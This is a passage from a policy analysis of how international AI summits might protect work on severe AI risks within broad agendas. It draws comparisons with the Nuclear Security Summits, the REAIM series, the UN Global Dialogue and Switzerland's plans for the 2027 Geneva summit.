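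This evidence suggests that the wider agenda accounts for a minority of the decline, perhaps a quarter to a third, though any such figure is a judgement. Competition between companies and states and the change of policy in Washington account for most of it. Those pressures also shaped the French agenda, so some of the apparent effect of widening would have happened under a shorter programme. The loss most clearly due to the agenda is the missing session in Paris, which would have taken a few hours. Neither of the two summits after Seoul held one.

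## Can a series protect a core on severe risks inside a broad agenda?

The French hosts of the 2025 AI summit could leave out a session on the Seoul pledges because no rule, committee or permanent staff required them to hold one. Organisers in other fields have tried to protect a dangerous subject by giving it its own series of meetings, some with an end date and some without. For AI, researchers have proposed reserving part of a broad summit for severe risks, and governments have begun to divide the subject among several forums.

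### A narrow series with an end date

In April 2009 President Barack Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists with enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium might be able to build a crude bomb, and dozens of countries kept such material at civilian reactors and laboratories. Delegations from 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010 for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

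Every participant had to accept each summit's communiqué, so these texts demanded little. Countries made firmer promises in two other ways. A government could make a national pledge about its own territory, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium or converting a reactor to run on safer fuel. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets", that went further than the communiqué. One of the most ambitious came in 2014, when 35 countries promised to build International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance into their own rules and to invite outside reviews. China and India joined later.

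Under this arrangement a reluctant government could weaken the communiqué but could not stop others from promising more. Ukraine, for example, pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it just before the Seoul summit, two years before Russia annexed Crimea.

By the White House's count in 2016, governments had made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and carried out about three-quarters of them. Countries had removed or eliminated 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 bombs. The White House also counted security upgrades at 32 buildings storing such material and new radiation detectors at more than 300 border crossings, airports and ports.

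The summits were only partly responsible, since the United States had been retrieving uranium from foreign reactors for years. The White House was also assessing its own project. Governments chose their own pledges, so a high completion rate may partly reflect easy promises. But removing the material was a real change and is hard to reverse, whereas AI companies have quietly taken back their promises to pause. The summits also gave leaders a deadline for having something to announce, much as the Paris deadline prompted five companies to publish safety frameworks.

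The agenda widened a little in Seoul. The summit took place a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the South Korean hosts added the relationship between preventing accidents and preventing theft or sabotage. They also gave more attention to radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, which terrorists could spread with ordinary explosives. These additions concerned many of the same facilities and officials, so they did not displace the original subject. The hosts kept North Korea's weapons programme off the formal agenda, although leaders discussed it on the sidelines.

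The narrow focus left most of the world's weapons-usable material largely unaddressed. The pledges dealt almost entirely with civilian material, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, estimated that more than four-fifths of the total was in military or other non-civilian programmes. Governments acknowledged in the communiqués that they were responsible for securing that material too, but they promised very little about it. Including it in the pledges would probably have kept some nuclear powers away.

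Russia, which has the largest stockpile, stayed away in 2016 anyway. Its officials objected that a limited group of countries was drafting guidance for organisations with many more members, and that the hosts had special privileges. They objected more to who took part than to the subject, and the conflict over Ukraine probably mattered more than either. Around the same time, Russia ended most of its joint work with the United States on securing material inside Russia.

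The leaders ended the series in 2016 and left action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two smaller partnerships. NTI later reported that progress had slowed, and by 2023 it was reporting that conditions were getting worse in some respects. The end date had encouraged governments to finish their work, but afterwards leaders no longer had to show progress at a summit.

### A narrow series that lost support

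The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. The series kept to one subject, and at each summit the hosts asked states to endorse a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
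| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 | No | No |

Reuters reported that 85 countries attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, so well over half declined to endorse its principles. The principles covered human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States were to share information about their oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security".

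The texts had become more specific since 2023, when governments agreed to little more than continuing the discussion, and this may have deterred some governments. American policy had also changed. We cannot tell from the numbers how much each cause mattered, but they show that a narrow agenda is not enough to keep governments committed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on the technology but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

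The nuclear summits largely avoided this dilemma because the threat came from terrorists. A government lost no military advantage by guarding a research reactor, and it gained if its neighbours did the same. The REAIM texts, by contrast, concerned what governments' own armed forces would do.

Severe AI risks include both kinds of problem. Most governments would gain if developers everywhere stopped models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, so national pledges and gift baskets could work there. Slowing the development of the most capable models is more like restraint in military AI. Each government fears that its rivals would continue, and reserving agenda time would not remove that fear.

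### A protected track inside a broad summit

In their guide for organisers of the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, and its member countries would set the agenda together. Track 2 would cover how advanced AI could serve the public and what it means for society. The host would choose its topics and invite a much larger group of countries. If governments issued declarations, they would concentrate their political effort on Track 1.

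The proposal includes several ways to carry work from one summit to the next.

- **A troika.** The previous, current and next hosts would plan together under a roadmap covering several years. The model is the European Union's system, in which three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme.
- **A small lasting staff.** A core team would stay on between summits and work with people the host appoints.
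- **Interim meetings.** Track 1 countries would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments and discuss new scientific evidence.

Velasco and colleagues prefer a small staff to a full secretariat, which would cost more and could reduce the freedom that makes heads of government want to host. Choosing an organisation to house a secretariat could also cause mistrust, since China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD. In a separate article, Velasco suggested working groups that would continue from one summit to the next, and goals for the following three to five years.

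#### Who would choose the members

Countries would qualify for Track 1 through their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their expert workforce or their regulations. Velasco and colleagues list 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The leading AI companies would take part too, possibly as observers.

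Track 1 members would review the criteria and choose future hosts from among themselves two years in advance. The guide does not settle who would choose the first members, which is the harder problem. Its short list, like any, is open to dispute. It includes Spain and Italy but not Israel or Brazil, which were both at Bletchley, and it has no country from Africa or Latin America. The summit would rotate among regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, so neither Africa nor Latin America could host until one of its countries became a member. Switzerland, the 2027 host, is not on the list either.

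Membership could instead depend on accepting a duty. For example, any country that agreed to give safety institutes early access to its developers' models could join. The nuclear gift baskets worked this way. But the countries whose participation matters most could choose to stay out.

#### Would excluded states reject the result?

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that critics would see Track 1 as a small club of rich countries making decisions for everyone else. They reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in broader institutions that deal with AI, and that Track 2 would be open to them. This gives excluded countries somewhere to speak but no influence over Track 1's decisions. Russia made much the same complaint about the nuclear summits.

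How much the objection matters depends on what the small group decides. If its members promise to restrain their own developers, outsiders lose little and have no rule to reject. Outsiders' consent matters much more if the group wants every country to police the use of models whose weights anyone can download, because each country would control part of the risk.

#### What the design would have changed

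A troika alone would probably not have secured the missing session in Paris. Its three hosts would have been South Korea, France and India, two of which wanted a broad agenda. The Track 1 committee is the more important safeguard, because it would have included Britain and could have put the Seoul pledges on the agenda.

The committee has two weaknesses. Velasco and colleagues would leave each host final authority over its summit's deliverables, so France could have held the session but left its results out of the closing statement. They also do not say whether the committee would decide by majority or consensus. If it needed consensus, the Trump administration could have blocked a discussion of thresholds in 2025, just as a single government could block verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. The design therefore protects work on severe risks better against an indifferent host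 than against a powerful government that opposes it.

### A division of labour with the United Nations

The broad agenda could also go to a separate forum. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects, all limited to non-military uses:

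- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to La Télé, several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister, speaking there for the Freedom Online Coalition of about 40 countries, asked the UN to set an example in its own use of AI. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva as countries debate global* (2026) covered another UN event in the city that week, the ITU's annual conference on useful applications of AI.

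Severe risks were part of the discussion at the Dialogue. A UN News preview, republished by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm". Governments at the AI summits have not used that language in a closing text since Bletchley. But the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments don't have to commit to anything.

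The UN Dialogue makes it easier to defend a small forum on severe risks. A government with no advanced developers can raise jobs, languages and access to computing power there, so it has less reason to demand that other forums cover them. Governments kept cybercrime largely out of the cyber talks in the same way, by leaving it to another UN committee. A small forum may also suit the United States, which voted in February 2026 against appointing the UN's scientific panel but has stayed in the network of safety institutes.

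The arrangement works only if a smaller forum takes on severe risks, and none has clearly done so. The institutes in the network test models but do not make policy, and both the G7 and the AI summits have turned to other subjects. If governments let the UN take over the broad agenda and do nothing else, the summits might lose their purpose and severe risks might still have no forum.

### How Geneva's plans compare

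Switzerland has published two priorities for the June 2027 summit, prosperity and safe use, but no plans for a reserved track, membership rule or permanent staff. Internal papers from 2025 by the Swiss foreign ministry and the environment, transport, energy and communications ministry (UVEK) give more detail. They are collected in UVEK's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026).

These papers describe an informal troika of past, present and future hosts, with no formal process for choosing the next one. In practice the current host has a large say. Switzerland therefore courted India, which rival candidates were also approaching. Switzerland co-chaired one of India's working groups and budgeted 130,000 francs for its campaign, including an exhibition stand in New Delhi. A government that needs the current host's approval has little reason to complain about a neglected pledge. Digital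 Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Switzerland also expects to work with the host after it, the United Arab Emirates. The three countries could pass work on severe risks to one another, but none has said that it will.

The draft budget of December 2025 suggests modest preparation on substance. It allots 85,000 francs to about five working groups, each with online sessions and one meeting in Geneva, and 575,000 to communication and visibility. Another 300,000 would pay for exhibition areas on the Swiss AI industry, culture and society, and development and humanitarian technology. These figures slightly understate the work on substance, because the budget mostly excludes officials' time, the main cost of negotiation. The draft also predates the summit's themes, and the government has since raised its estimate of the total cost.

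Switzerland plans a meeting of ministers because hosting heads of government would cost several million francs more. Meeting at that level would not necessarily weaken commitments on severe risks, since ministers wrote the series' most precise passages on them in Seoul. But ministers are less likely than heads of government to be able to settle a conditional pause between the United States and China.

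The format would make a narrow core fairly easy to arrange. The main summit is a two-day, invitation-only event, and its catering was budgeted for about 2,200 people. The ITU's much larger conference was due in Geneva the same week. Swiss officials wrote in 2025 that their budget would require them to focus on the main summit and leave the surrounding programme to others. The organisers could therefore reserve the main summit for advanced AI and move the broad topics to the surrounding events, without excluding any subject.

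Swiss officials have given few signs that they intend to protect a core on severe risks at the Geneva summit. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who represents Switzerland in AI negotiations, told the Swiss engineering academy SATW that the summit will concentrate on topics with a chance of "the broadest possible consensus" (*Geneva as a stage*, 2026). That approach works against including severe risks, because the United States and China have not both endorsed a text that names them since 2023. In his New Delhi statement (*From New Delhi to Geneva*), Schneider highlighted a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whose negotiations he had led. Netzwoche reports that Rösti said the summit's most important aim is to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects.

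There is some pressure in the other direction. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants the summit to lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme AI risks, like those for nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and large banks. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, also calls for independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He and members of every parliamentary group have submitted a motion demanding more ambition and money for the summit. The government has asked parliament to adopt the motion.

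Swiss participants in a consultation also asked for openness about how organisers set the agenda, choose participants and use submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). This openness would show who had left severe risks off the agenda, but it would not guarantee them a place.

Under current plans, the Geneva summit will probably produce general language on safety and no new government commitment on severe risks. The most realistic way to do better is a gift basket, in which a dozen willing governments and several companies could promise to report on safety frameworks, share test results or protect model weights, while everyone else signed a broader text. The host would only need to provide a room and time on the programme.

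Outsiders will be able to check several things, some of them before the summit opens:

- **Working groups.** Does the written task of any group mention advanced models, mass-casualty weapons or loss of control? "Safe use" alone would not count.
- **The programme.** Is there a session at which the companies that signed in Seoul report on their frameworks, and governments on their thresholds?
- **Sponsors.** The draft terms offered anyone paying 250,000 francs or more a panel seat in the official programme. The final terms should show whether those seats survived the government's later rule on sponsors.
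- **The closing text.** Does any paragraph explicitly name a severe risk?
- **Pledges.** Does each have named signatories, a deadline and someone responsible for reporting on it in the Emirates in 2028?
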